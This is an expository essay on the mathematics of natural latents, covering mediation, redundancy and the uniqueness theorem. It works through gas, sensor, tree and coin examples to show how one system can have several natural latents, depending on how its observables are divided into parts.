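# Which natural latent does a human concept refer to, when a system has several at different scales?

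## What is a natural latent, and in what sense is it unique?

A natural latent is a hidden variable that carries exactly the information that several parts of a system share. The usual example is the temperature of a gas. In a sealed tank of air at equilibrium, a thermometer reading at one end predicts the reading at the other. Given the temperature, further detail about the molecules at one end doesn't help to predict those at the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that, for any choice of parts, a system has at most one natural latent, up to a change of labels.

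The result bears on an old question about concepts. Suppose one person says the tank's temperature is 20 °C. A second person models the same air as about 10²⁵ molecules, each with a position and a velocity, and has no variable labelled "temperature". Which variable in the second model, or function of its variables, does the first person's word name? The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the general difficulty that two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have quite different internal structures. This difficulty arises between people of different cultures, between an old scientific theory and its successor, and between humans and AI systems. If the tank had only one natural latent, that latent would be the obvious thing for the word to name. But a system can have several at different scales, so we would still need to determine which one the word names.

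### Observables, latents and bits

An observable is a variable whose distribution the two modellers agree on. They group their observables into blocks $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and such a grouping is called a division of the observables. In the tank, $X_1$ might be the full state of the molecules in a pocket of air at the left end, and $X_2$ the same for a pocket at the right. A latent variable, or latent, is a variable that a model includes to explain the observables, such as the unknown bias of a coin that affects a run of heads and tails. It is usually written $\Lambda$.

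Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and the suit of a random playing card has two. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average number of bits still needed to specify $Y$ after learning $X$. Somebody who knows that a card is red needs one more bit to specify its suit, so $H(\text{suit} \mid \text{colour}) = 1$. The suit determines the colour, so $H(\text{colour} \mid \text{suit}) = 0$. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier and shorter treatment of the same mathematics, treats $X$ as determining $Y$ when $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero, and as approximately determining it when $H(Y \mid X)$ is close to zero.

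### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent has to meet two conditions. Mediation requires that the blocks be independent of one another once the latent is known:

$$P[X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_i P[X_i \mid \Lambda]$$

Whatever $X_1$ has to do with $X_2$ then goes by way of $\Lambda$. Redundancy requires that one can work out the latent from any single block. In the exact case there is a function $f_i$ for each block such that

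$$\Lambda = f_i(X_i) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

and in the approximate case $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$, where $\varepsilon$ is some small number of bits. (Mediation has an approximate form too, with an error in bits that measures how far the true distribution lies from the product above.) Mediation makes sure that the latent holds all the shared information, and redundancy that it holds only shared information.

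*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes a field of tulips and sunflowers, and includes a table of two variables with ten values each, which can stand for the plants' heights and colours. Suppose half the plants are tulips, with heights in bins 1 to 5 and colours in five shades of red. The other half are sunflowers, with heights in bins 6 to 10 and colours in five shades of yellow. Within each species, every combination of height and shade is equally likely. Learning a plant's height cuts the possible shades from ten to five, which is one bit of information, and that bit is the species. Given the species, height and shade are independent, and either one alone is enough to identify the species.

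A constant is trivially redundant, since it can be computed from anything, but it fails mediation because it leaves the whole bit shared by height and shade unexplained. The complete record of height and shade mediates perfectly, because someone who has both has nothing left to learn about either. But it fails redundancy, because someone who knows only the height still needs $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, to determine the shade.

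Every exact natural latent over two observables has the same structure as this example. *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* describes that structure as a table of probabilities that divides into blocks. Each value of $X_1$ and each value of $X_2$ occurs in only one block, the two variables are independent within each block, and the natural latent is the block's label. Many distributions do not have this structure even approximately, and those distributions have no natural latent.

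*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion essay, uses coin flips to give an example of each kind. In one, a coin of unknown bias is flipped three times, and each flip is a block. The bias is the obvious candidate for a natural latent, and it mediates because the flips are independent given the bias. But a single flip doesn't determine the bias, so redundancy fails. No other latent works either. A redundant latent would have to be a function of the first flip alone and a function of the second alone, and the two functions would always have to give the same value. All four combinations of two flips can occur, so only a constant meets this requirement. A constant does not mediate, because the flips are correlated. If every bias was equally likely initially, a head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3.

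Suppose the coin is flipped 1,000 times, with the first 500 flips as one batch and the second 500 as the other. The batches are still independent given the bias, but this time either batch gives an estimate of the bias that is good to within a few percentage points. The bias is therefore a natural latent over the two batches if it is stated only to about that precision, since no finite number of flips determines it exactly.

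The bias also qualifies as a natural latent in a weaker sense if we keep the single flips as blocks. Weak redundancy requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one block is left out, and any 999 of the 1,000 flips give nearly the same estimate of the bias. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* calls such a latent a weak natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell still recommend the batches. The error bound they can prove grows with the number of blocks, so two large blocks give a much tighter bound than a thousand small ones.

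### The uniqueness theorem

The central theorem is that if a latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the blocks, and a latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the same blocks, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Wentworth and Lorell call this "Mediator Determines Redund", where a "redund" is a redundant variable.

With two blocks, one can picture the mediator as the only pipe connecting $X_1$ to $X_2$. Anything present in full at both ends must have come through the pipe, so someone who inspects the pipe can find it.

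In the exact case, the picture becomes a short proof. Redundancy gives $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given any value of $\Lambda$, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too, since each depends on only one block. But they are also always equal, so neither can vary, because if they did, the value of one would reveal the value of the other. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

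The theorem also holds approximately. If the mediation error is $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and the redundancy error is $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, then $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always match, so the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The bias mediates exactly, so the mediation error is zero and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from coins that are close to fair.

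Three consequences follow for any natural latent $\Lambda$, almost without further work.

Since $\Lambda$ is redundant, every other mediator determines it. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in that no other mediator contains less information. In the tank, the complete history of all the air between the two pockets would also make them independent, and one could compute the temperature from that history.

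Since $\Lambda$ is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable, and in this sense it is the largest of them. Carol's majority is a smaller redundant variable. Either batch is enough to determine it, but it only narrows the bias to between a half and one, so conditioning on it does not make the batches independent.

Finally, let $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ both be natural latents over the same blocks. Each is a mediator and each is redundant, so each determines the other. They are equivalent latents, meaning that they carry the same information, as a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit do. Here, "unique" means unique up to this equivalence. Equivalent latents can also use different variables. For a gas in a piston that can exchange heat, volume and matter with its surroundings, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives temperature, pressure and number density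 together as the natural latent over separate pockets at one moment. By the ideal gas law, any two of these fix the third, so a physicist who tracks temperature and pressure is using the same latent as one who tracks pressure and density.

Uniqueness depends on the strict definition of redundancy, under which each block determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell first worked with a looser definition. A "stochastic" natural latent still has to mediate, but each block need only give as much information about it as all the blocks give together, which may not be enough to determine its value. A reader's comment under *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* gives an example. Whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples both depend on the room's temperature. If both change at the same temperature, then someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about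 the temperature from the skin, so temperature passes the looser test. But each sign reveals only whether the temperature is above or below the switching point, so only that passes the strict test. Under the looser definition, a natural latent with random noise attached is also still a natural latent, so strict equivalence is lost.

For some years it was unclear how much the two definitions differ, and a proof that Wentworth and Lorell announced in 2025 had an invalid step. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, gave a computer-checked proof for two observables that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one also exists, with total error at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. The multiple was 1,771 in the first version. Others soon reduced it to 96 and showed that it cannot be lower than about 1.9. Until somebody narrows that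 range, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only where the stochastic latent is very nearly exact.

### Why only natural latents are sure to translate

I'll call the two people with models of the tank Alice and Bob, as Wentworth and Lorell do. Alice has her own latent. All she knows about Bob's model is that it assigns the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$ as hers does, and that its latents mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$. She would like a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's latents, so that anyone who knew his could compute hers.

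If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latents are guaranteed to determine it, because his form a mediator, hers is redundant, and every mediator determines every redundant variable. This holds even for the model with 10²⁵ molecules. Any description of the air that accounts for the connection between the two pockets also determines the temperature.

The converse is also true, so only a natural latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent whatever he picks. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent. It mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because somebody who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about it from $X_2$. He can also use $X_2$, for the same reason. The exact state of one pocket would be an odd latent for a gas, but the assumptions allow it. If Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the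 redundancy condition. Her latent also mediates, as every latent here must, so it is natural.

A latent that isn't natural may still be translatable, because Bob's model may happen to contain what Alice needs. The guarantee also runs only one way. Bob's latents determine Alice's natural latents, but hers are guaranteed to determine his only if his are natural too. For example, one can't work out a list of molecules from a temperature.

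### The same observables, divided in the same way

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob can agree, or converge, on some way to break up the observables into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption openly and call it crucial. They usually picture the blocks as regions separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require it. Whether such agreement can be taken for granted is disputed. Even in their closing discussion, they leave the two agents to find out "which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world".

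Every step of the proof uses the assumption, because "mediator" and "redundant" are defined only relative to a choice of blocks. For example, a thousand coin flips have no natural latent in the strict sense when each flip is its own block, for the same reason as with three flips. If the same flips, with the same probabilities, are divided into two batches of 500, they do have one, the bias. Now suppose Alice's latent is natural over one division of the observables and Bob's over another. Bob's latent may not mediate between Alice's blocks, and hers may not mediate between his. If neither does, the theorem does not connect the two latents in either direction.

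## How can one system have several natural latents at different scales?

The natural latent of a tank of gas can be a single number or a list of every molecule's state, depending on how one divides the gas into parts.

### A gas in space and in time

For two pockets of air at opposite ends of the tank at one moment, the natural latent is the temperature. The pockets have to be some way apart because neighbouring pockets exchange molecules, which relates them in ways that temperature doesn't explain. The full microstate, the position and velocity of every molecule in the tank, also mediates between the pockets, but nobody could work it out from one small pocket. Even if each molecule in the rest of the tank had only one unknown bit, about 10²⁵ bits would be undetermined.

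Now let $X_1$ be the whole tank at noon and $X_2$ the whole tank one second later. Suppose that the tank is isolated and that its molecules follow exact, reversible laws, as Newton's are. Then there is a function $\varphi$ that turns the earlier state into the later one, and it can be run backwards:

$$X_2 = \varphi(X_1), \qquad X_1 = \varphi^{-1}(X_2).$$

The full microstate at noon now meets both conditions. It mediates because it is one of the two blocks, and it is redundant because one can compute it from either block. Temperature is still redundant, since either snapshot reveals it, but it no longer mediates, because the rest of the noon snapshot provides much more information about the later state even when the noon temperature is known.

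That result needs perfect snapshots. *Approximate Natural Latents have Exact Prices* analyzes two nearly identical readings that each contain a little noise and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, either reading will do as the latent. If $\rho$ is any less, a latent that mediates exactly must contain at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits that the second reading would still add to the first. This minimum approaches half a bit as the readings become more alike, but drops to zero when they are identical. A latent that leaves some of the correlation unexplained does better, but for nearly identical readings the larger of its two errors is still at least about a fifth of a bit. These bounds are for a single pair of readings, and a gas has many coordinates to measure.

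With a longer delay, most of the detail becomes useless for prediction. If collisions multiply any small error by ten in each short interval, a reading accurate to ten digits predicts almost nothing about a molecule's position after ten intervals. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* explains that the early snapshot still constrains the later state, but nearly all of what it reveals is about the leading digits in combination with digits too fine to measure. It is like being told that two hidden coins landed the same way up, which reveals nothing about either coin alone. Energy is an exception because the gas conserves it, so an error in the initial measurement of energy doesn't grow.

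*The Telephone Theorem* gives a more general argument. Take a long series of snapshots of the gas. The information that each one carries about the first can't rise over time or go below zero, so it must level off. The information left at that point must lie in quantities that one can compute from each snapshot and that stay the same from one snapshot to the next. For a box of gas, these are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. The theorem doesn't show how to find such quantities in an unfamiliar system.

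In a sealed tank of known size and contents, the energy is the natural latent for two coarse snapshots taken a long time apart. Wentworth and Lorell check both conditions for a natural latent. Chaos makes the details at the two times independent once the energy is known, and conservation lets us calculate the energy from either snapshot. At equilibrium the energy determines the temperature, so these snapshots have the same natural latent as widely separated pockets of the tank.

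Intermediate delays between snapshots give intermediate latents. If one end of the tank starts out warmer, snapshots a second apart share the pattern of warm and cool regions as well as the total energy, while snapshots a day apart share only the energy. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same effect in any process whose next state depends only on its present one. If part of the state stays constant over some period while the rest is thoroughly scrambled, the constant part is approximately the natural latent between the start and the end. Whether this makes temperature a better candidate than the microstate for what people mean is a further question about dynamics.

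### Two pistons

The tank's latents came partly from changing the delay and the precision. Wentworth and Lorell give another example that involves only one moment. Two equally wide cylinders of gas are closed by pistons that push against each other. Near equilibrium, the gases have the same pressure $P$, but they can have different temperatures, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and different densities.

If each cylinder is a block, the natural latent is $P$ alone. One can measure $P$ in either cylinder, and given $P$, the first gas gives no further information about the second, as long as nothing else links their temperatures. If the blocks are separate pockets of gas within the first cylinder, the natural latent is $(P, T_1)$, as for any single gas in a piston. Within the second cylinder, it is $(P, T_2)$.

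Another division gives all three numbers. The first block contains one pocket of gas from each cylinder, and the second contains another pocket from each. $P$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ can then be found from either block, and given those, the remaining details are independent. The same two bodies of gas therefore have natural latents of one, two and three numbers. The natural latent across the cylinders also depends on the apparatus. If the cylinders exchange heat but don't push against each other, they share a temperature, but their pressures can differ.

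Different ways of dividing a system into blocks can give natural latents that describe different things about it, rather than coarser and finer versions of the same thing. Wentworth and Lorell also consider a wooden chair. If the blocks are the chair's parts at one moment, and its shape is already known, the natural latent is the chair's position and orientation, since anyone who knows the place and angle of one leg can work out those of the other parts. If the blocks are the whole chair at widely separated times, the natural latent is its shape. Somebody can know the chair's shape without knowing where it is, or know where it is without knowing its shape.

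### Four sensors

We can go through every division of a small invented system. A building has two rooms, with sensors $X_{11}$ and $X_{12}$ in the first and $X_{21}$ and $X_{22}$ in the second. Each sensor reports three bits. The first, $G$, is whether the building's heating is on. The second is whether the light is on in the sensor's own room, which is $A_1$ in the first room and $A_2$ in the second. The third is random noise that no other sensor reports. The seven underlying bits (one for the heating, two for the lights and four for the noise) are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

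There are seven ways to put four sensors into two blocks.

| First block | Second block | Natural latent | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{11}, X_{12}$ | $X_{21}, X_{22}$ | $G$ | 1 |
| $X_{11}$ | $X_{12}, X_{21}, X_{22}$ | $(G, A_1)$ | 2 |
| $X_{12}$ | $X_{11}, X_{21}, X_{22}$ | $(G, A_1)$ | 2 |
| $X_{21}$ | $X_{11}, X_{12}, X_{22}$ | $(G, A_2)$ | 2 |
| $X_{22}$ | $X_{11}, X_{12}, X_{21}$ | $(G, A_2)$ | 2 |
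| $X_{11}, X_{21}$ | $X_{12}, X_{22}$ | $(G, A_1, A_2)$ | 3 |
| $X_{11}, X_{22}$ | $X_{12}, X_{21}$ | $(G, A_1, A_2)$ | 3 |

In the second row, for instance, $X_{11}$ contains $G$, $A_1$ and its own noise. The other block also contains $G$, and it contains $A_1$ because $X_{12}$ is in the same room. Either block therefore determines $(G, A_1)$. Given those two bits, only noise is left in $X_{11}$, and that noise is independent of everything else. In the last two rows, each block has a sensor in both rooms, so the blocks share both lights as well as the heating.

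Mutual information gives a second way to check the sizes. Any two variables, even a pair without a natural latent, have a largest variable that can be computed from either one alone. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) calls this the maximal common variable. Its entropy never exceeds the mutual information, which is the number of bits that either variable reveals about the other. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) states that the two amounts are equal exactly when the original variables are independent given the common variable, which is the mediation condition. An exact natural latent over two blocks must therefore have as many bits as their mutual information. In the last row, each block contains five distinct bits and the whole system contains seven, so the mutual information is $5 + 5 - 7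 = 3$ bits. For the split by room, it is $4 + 4 - 7 = 1$ bit.

A little noise can destroy exact latents like these. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* takes a fair bit and a copy of it, and replaces the copy with a fresh coin flip one per cent of the time. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but every combination of the two values is now possible, so only a constant can be computed with certainty from each value alone. If the sensors misread the heating in this way, each would leave about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about $G$, and the table would still hold approximately.

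If each sensor is its own block, there is no natural latent. Sensors in different rooms have only $G$ in common, so any variable that each of the four determines is a function of $G$. Such a variable can't mediate between the sensors, because $X_{11}$ and $X_{12}$ are still correlated given $G$ through the light in their room. The six ways to group the sensors into three blocks fail for a similar reason. With weak redundancy, the four single sensors have a natural latent, $(G, A_1, A_2)$, because any three of them determine all three bits.

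Arranged by which can be computed from which, the four latents in the table form a diamond:

```
            (G, A1, A2)          3 bits
             /       \
        (G, A1)     (G, A2)      2 bits
             \       /
                 G               1 bit
```

Following the lines down from a latent leads to the latents it determines. $G$ is nested in all the others. But neither $(G, A_1)$ nor $(G, A_2)$ determines the other, because neither light gives any information about the other. The two latents have the same number of bits and come from the same kind of division, so stating how fine a latent is doesn't identify which of them is meant. The pistons have the same structure, with pressure in place of $G$ and the two temperatures in place of the lights.

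There are fewer distinct latents than divisions. Seven divisions gave four latents here, and many different choices of air pocket give the same temperature, so there must be some rules about when divisions agree. But the system still has several latents, and the probabilities don't determine which of the four a phrase such as "conditions in the building" refers to.

### Trees and kinds of tree

Ordinary concepts behave in much the same way. In an example from online discussion of natural latents, the only trees in a region are firs. Someone who grew up there would have a concept of "tree" that included everything firs have in common, and might not recognise an acacia as a tree. This concept is too narrow, but it contains all the information in the broader concept of "tree", because whatever is true of both firs and acacias is true of firs.

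Now suppose the system is a mixed wood of firs, acacias and elms, with each tree as a block. The unknowns are what each tree is like, to someone who hasn't studied them yet. "Tree", meaning what all of them have in common, doesn't mediate, because two firs resemble each other in more ways than a fir resembles an elm. "Fir" isn't redundant, because you can't learn about firs by looking at an acacia. No other variable meets both conditions, so there is no natural latent over the individual trees.

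"Tree" does work one level up, where the blocks are what firs, acacias and elms are each like. Each block is itself a latent over trees of one type, and each contains the general facts about trees. If the types are otherwise independent, those general facts also mediate, so "tree" is a natural latent over other latents. Redundancy requires only that a function from facts about firs to facts about trees exists. One has to compare at least two types to find it, so somebody who has seen only firs still can't tell which of their features belong to trees in general.

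The building has the same pattern if the two rooms stand for firs and acacias and the sensors stand for individual trees. The individual trees have no natural latent, and splitting them by type gives a natural latent containing only what all the trees share. The splits that cross the rooms correspond to two mixed samples, each containing both firs and acacias, and their natural latent includes the facts particular to each type.

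This complicates Wentworth and Lorell's account of "dog". They point out that a single dog is a poor block because it may have three legs when dogs in general have four, so they use random batches of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs. But if two batches both contain plenty of poodles and greyhounds, each shows what those breeds are like. A latent that left this out would not explain why the poodles in one batch resemble those in the other. The natural latent over random batches therefore includes the breeds, and it corresponds to the top of the diamond. To get only what all dogs share, one would have to make each breed a block. Either latent could reasonably be called "what dogs are like".

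Dividing a system even more finely can leave no natural latent over its pieces. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a proposal for learning hierarchies of concepts, considers a dog as a collection of atoms. No single atom shows that it belongs to a dog, but a skull, a paw or a strand of DNA does. These parts contain very different numbers of atoms, so no single block size is right for the whole animal. Given that the object is an ordinary animal, its species is plausibly a natural latent over such parts, but it isn't one over the atoms.

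The same proposal raises the difficulty of an object that belongs to two hierarchies at once. In a toy shop, everything is a product and most things are toys. Some of the toys are cars and some are construction sets. A LEGO car is both, and neither category contains the other, so two concepts lie one level above it. Likewise, a gear is an instance of the kind "gear" and also a component of a particular machine. The number of levels also varies, since an item that isn't a toy has fewer categories above it. So one can't move every concept up a level by accepting a little more error everywhere.

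### Does every subset of dogs have its own latent?

Robert Adragna, commenting on Wentworth and Lorell's essay, argued that if dogs can be grouped by breed, they can also be grouped in so many other ways that the number of natural latents becomes unmanageable. Just 20 dogs have more than a million subsets. The dogs in each subset share whatever all dogs share, plus anything else they happen to have in common. A subset of grey dogs with three legs would have "dog, grey, three-legged" as its natural latent. No AI system could learn all of these latents, so Adragna asked for a principle that picks out the ones it would learn.

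There are fewer distinct latents than the objection implies. Suppose someone forms the subset by choosing dogs because they are grey and have three legs. Colour and number of legs then describe which dogs are under discussion. A latent is a variable, and within this subset each of these properties has only one possible value, so they have zero entropy and add nothing to the latent. "Dog, grey, three-legged" and "dog" are therefore equivalent latents over this subset.

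Suppose instead that someone picks the dogs from a list without looking at them, and they all turn out to be grey. This time the colour was uncertain, but if the dogs are unrelated, the first dog's colour gave no information about the second's. The match is a coincidence, like two coins both landing heads, so colour isn't redundant. The two halves of a large random subset have roughly the same natural latent as two random batches of all dogs.

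A subset has its own latent only if its members share something that the selection criteria don't already determine, and that one can learn from some members and apply to the rest. Poodles pass this test easily, because they share many traits besides the ones used to pick them out. Three-legged dogs might pass too, since someone who has never seen one walk could learn the gait from one group and expect it in another. Grey dogs probably share little beyond their colour and what all dogs have in common. The test rules out most of Adragna's million subsets, but his question still applies to the breeds and to any crosses, litters and working types that also pass.

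## When do two divisions of the observables have to give the same latent?

Every pair of well-separated pockets of air in the tank gives the same natural latent, but the seven ways of splitting the four sensors give four different ones. Three rules explain much of this difference. They are derived here from the definitions and the uniqueness theorem, not taken from Wentworth and Lorell.

### Dropping and merging blocks

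The drop rule is that a latent natural over several blocks stays natural when we ignore some of them, provided at least two remain. Suppose $\Lambda$ is natural over $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and we ignore $X_3$. Summing the mediation equation over every value of $X_3$ leaves

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda],$$

so $\Lambda$ still mediates. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determined $\Lambda$ before, and they still do. Two blocks have to remain because a lone block has nothing to be independent of, and any function of it would pass both tests. In the discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell agree with a reader on a closely related point: the uniqueness theorem needs redundancy over only two distinct observables, however many there are.

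The merge rule is that a latent stays natural when we join blocks, as long as at least two blocks remain. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent given $\Lambda$, then the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ is independent of $X_3$ given $\Lambda$. And if $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, so does the pair.

Neither error grows under either rule. The mediation error measures all the dependence left among the blocks once $\Lambda$ is known, and ignoring a block can only remove some of it. Merging $X_1$ with $X_2$ removes exactly the dependence between those two:

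$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}}(X_1, X_2, X_3) = \varepsilon_{\text{med}}\big((X_1, X_2), X_3\big) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda),$$

where the last term is the mutual information between $X_1$ and $X_2$ given $\Lambda$. As for redundancy, $H(\Lambda \mid X_1, X_2)$ is never more than $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$, since extra data can't increase average uncertainty.

Now suppose that Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ is natural over one division and Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ over another. If dropping and merging can turn both divisions into the same division, with at least two blocks, call that division a common coarsening. Both latents are natural over it, so by the uniqueness theorem they are equivalent. This is the common-coarsening rule. In the approximate case,

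$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}^{B} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}^{A},$$

and the same holds with the names swapped. The errors are those of the original divisions, so the dropping and merging cost nothing. Two blocks are enough for the last step, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the uniqueness theorem in just this form, for two subsets A and B of the data.

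If Alice studies air pockets 1, 2 and 3 and Bob studies 2, 3 and 4, each can drop one pocket to leave 2 and 3, so they must have the same latent. If Alice studies only pockets 1 and 2 and Bob only 3 and 4, their divisions have no common coarsening. But temperature is natural over all four pockets together, so by the drop rule it is also natural over Alice's pair and over Bob's. In the same way, a natural latent over any division is also natural over every coarser division.

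### The rules applied to the four sensors

A division into two blocks can't be coarsened further, because dropping or merging blocks would leave only one. Two different two-block divisions of the sensors therefore never share a coarsening, so under the rule, all seven can have different latents.

The rules do explain why there is no natural latent over the four single sensors. Merging blocks preserves a natural latent, so if there were one, all seven two-block divisions would have the same latent. But splitting by room gives only the heating bit $G$, while splitting across the rooms gives $(G, A_1, A_2)$. None of the six three-block groupings has a natural latent either, because each can be merged into two-block divisions with different latents.

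Some of the seven divisions give the same latent even though no rule requires it. Setting $X_{11}$ against the other three sensors gives $(G, A_1)$, and so does setting $X_{12}$ against the other three. Dropping observables from a block preserves mediation, but it preserves redundancy only if the observables left in that block still determine the latent. In both divisions we can drop the sensors in the second room, which leaves $X_{11}$ against $X_{12}$.

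The two divisions that cross the rooms can't be trimmed in this way, because each block needs a sensor from each room. They give the same latent only because of how this building is wired. If $X_{11}$ and $X_{22}$ also reported a bit that no other sensor received, that bit would be in the latent of the division that separates them, but not in the latent of the division that puts them in the same block.

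### Why weak redundancy breaks the rules

Dropping a block can change the weak natural latent, because weak redundancy requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one block is missing. Over the four single sensors, $(G, A_1, A_2)$ meets this condition. If $X_{22}$ is dropped, it fails the condition over the remaining three, because leaving out $X_{21}$ as well removes every reading of the second room's light. The weak natural latent over those three sensors is $(G, A_1)$ instead.

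A weak natural latent is still unique for any one division. If we fix the value of any mediator and change the blocks one at a time, each change leaves the weakly redundant latent the same, because the other blocks determine it. The mediator therefore determines the latent. But two different divisions no longer have to give the same latent.

Merging observables can also change the latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends converting weak redundancy into the strict kind by grouping many observables into two or three large chunks. For a thousand flips of one coin, this works well however we choose the chunks, as long as each has plenty of flips. For the sensors, the result depends on whether the chunks keep each room's sensors together or split them up. Someone who converts a weak latent into a strict one this way may therefore also be choosing its level of detail.

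### How precisely can one state a latent?

Even when the division is fixed, a latent can be stated to more or fewer digits. Carol's coin, with its two batches of 1,000 flips, shows the effect of this choice. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Wentworth and Lorell get this figure by calculating the uncertainty that remains for each possible number of heads in the second batch, then averaging the results. They weight every number from 0 to 1,000 equally because every bias is equally likely at the start.

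As a rough check, a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. About 6 per cent of coins are in that range, and each leaves up to one bit of doubt. Tracking the two batches separately also halves the theorem's bound of 0.12 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority without error.

The majority is nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the majority accounts for only 0.94 bits of that.

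We can explain more of what the batches share by rounding less coarsely. Let the latent be the fraction of heads in the first batch, sorted into $K$ equal bins. This latent has $\log_2 K$ bits, and the second batch reveals all but $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ of them. Whatever is left of the shared information is the mediation error:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{med}} \approx 3.88 - \log_2 K + \varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

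The table uses a normal approximation to the counts, which reproduces Wentworth and Lorell's 0.058 for two bins.

| Number of bins | Width of each bin | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 0.04 |

With a hundred bins, the latent explains nearly everything the batches share, but most of its detail is chance variation that the second batch doesn't repeat. If we tolerate up to one bit of each error, about 11 to 22 bins will pass, but no number of bins passes if we tolerate only half a bit.

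*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a die's bias, stated "to reasonable precision", as a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 rolls. The table shows how much the latents that fit such a phrase can differ. The latent with 22 bins splits each of the 11 bins in half, so it determines the 11-bin latent but contains one more bit. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which guarantees only that one latent determines the other to within three bits when the errors are up to one bit each.

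Longer batches make finer bins possible, but they don't remove the conflict between the two errors. Suppose the latent is a die's exact bias, which mediates perfectly. *Approximate Natural Latents have Exact Prices* calculates that a second run of rolls always adds about half a bit to what a first run of equal length reveals about the bias. This is because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit however much data there was before. The errors do become smaller relative to the information the batches share. Two batches of 100,000 coin flips share about 7.2 bits, and the best rounding still has errors of roughly two-thirds of a bit.

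### Does a noisy latent always have a strict version?

Carol's exact bias is an approximate stochastic natural latent. It mediates perfectly between the two batches, and each batch reveals all but about half a bit of what both together reveal about it, so the total error is about one bit. It isn't a strict latent, because neither batch determines it exactly. But the first batch's fraction of heads, sorted into 16 bins, is an approximate strict latent with a total error of about 1.3 bits. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate strict one does too.

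The 2025 attempt, *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural*, claimed an error bound of about nine times the original error. It first resampled the latent, replacing it with a new value drawn from its distribution given $X_2$ alone. The new latent can depend on $X_1$ only through $X_2$. The second step merged any values of an optimised latent that made the same predictions, leaving a function of the data.

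The resampling step relied on an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed to be false. Its proof scaled all the errors down until they were tiny, and then wrongly treated the distributions as almost equal. If a rare outcome has probability 0.001 in one distribution and 0.01 in another, dividing both by a million still leaves the second ten times the first. Gillen and Harwood then found cases where resampling multiplies the error by an arbitrarily large factor.

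Lorell's 2026 proof establishes the conclusion, but with a factor of 96 instead of nine. For Carol's coin, it guarantees a strict latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits, which is useless because a constant has a total error of only 3.9 bits. The rounded fraction's error is far below the guaranteed bound, which suggests that the proof is loose.

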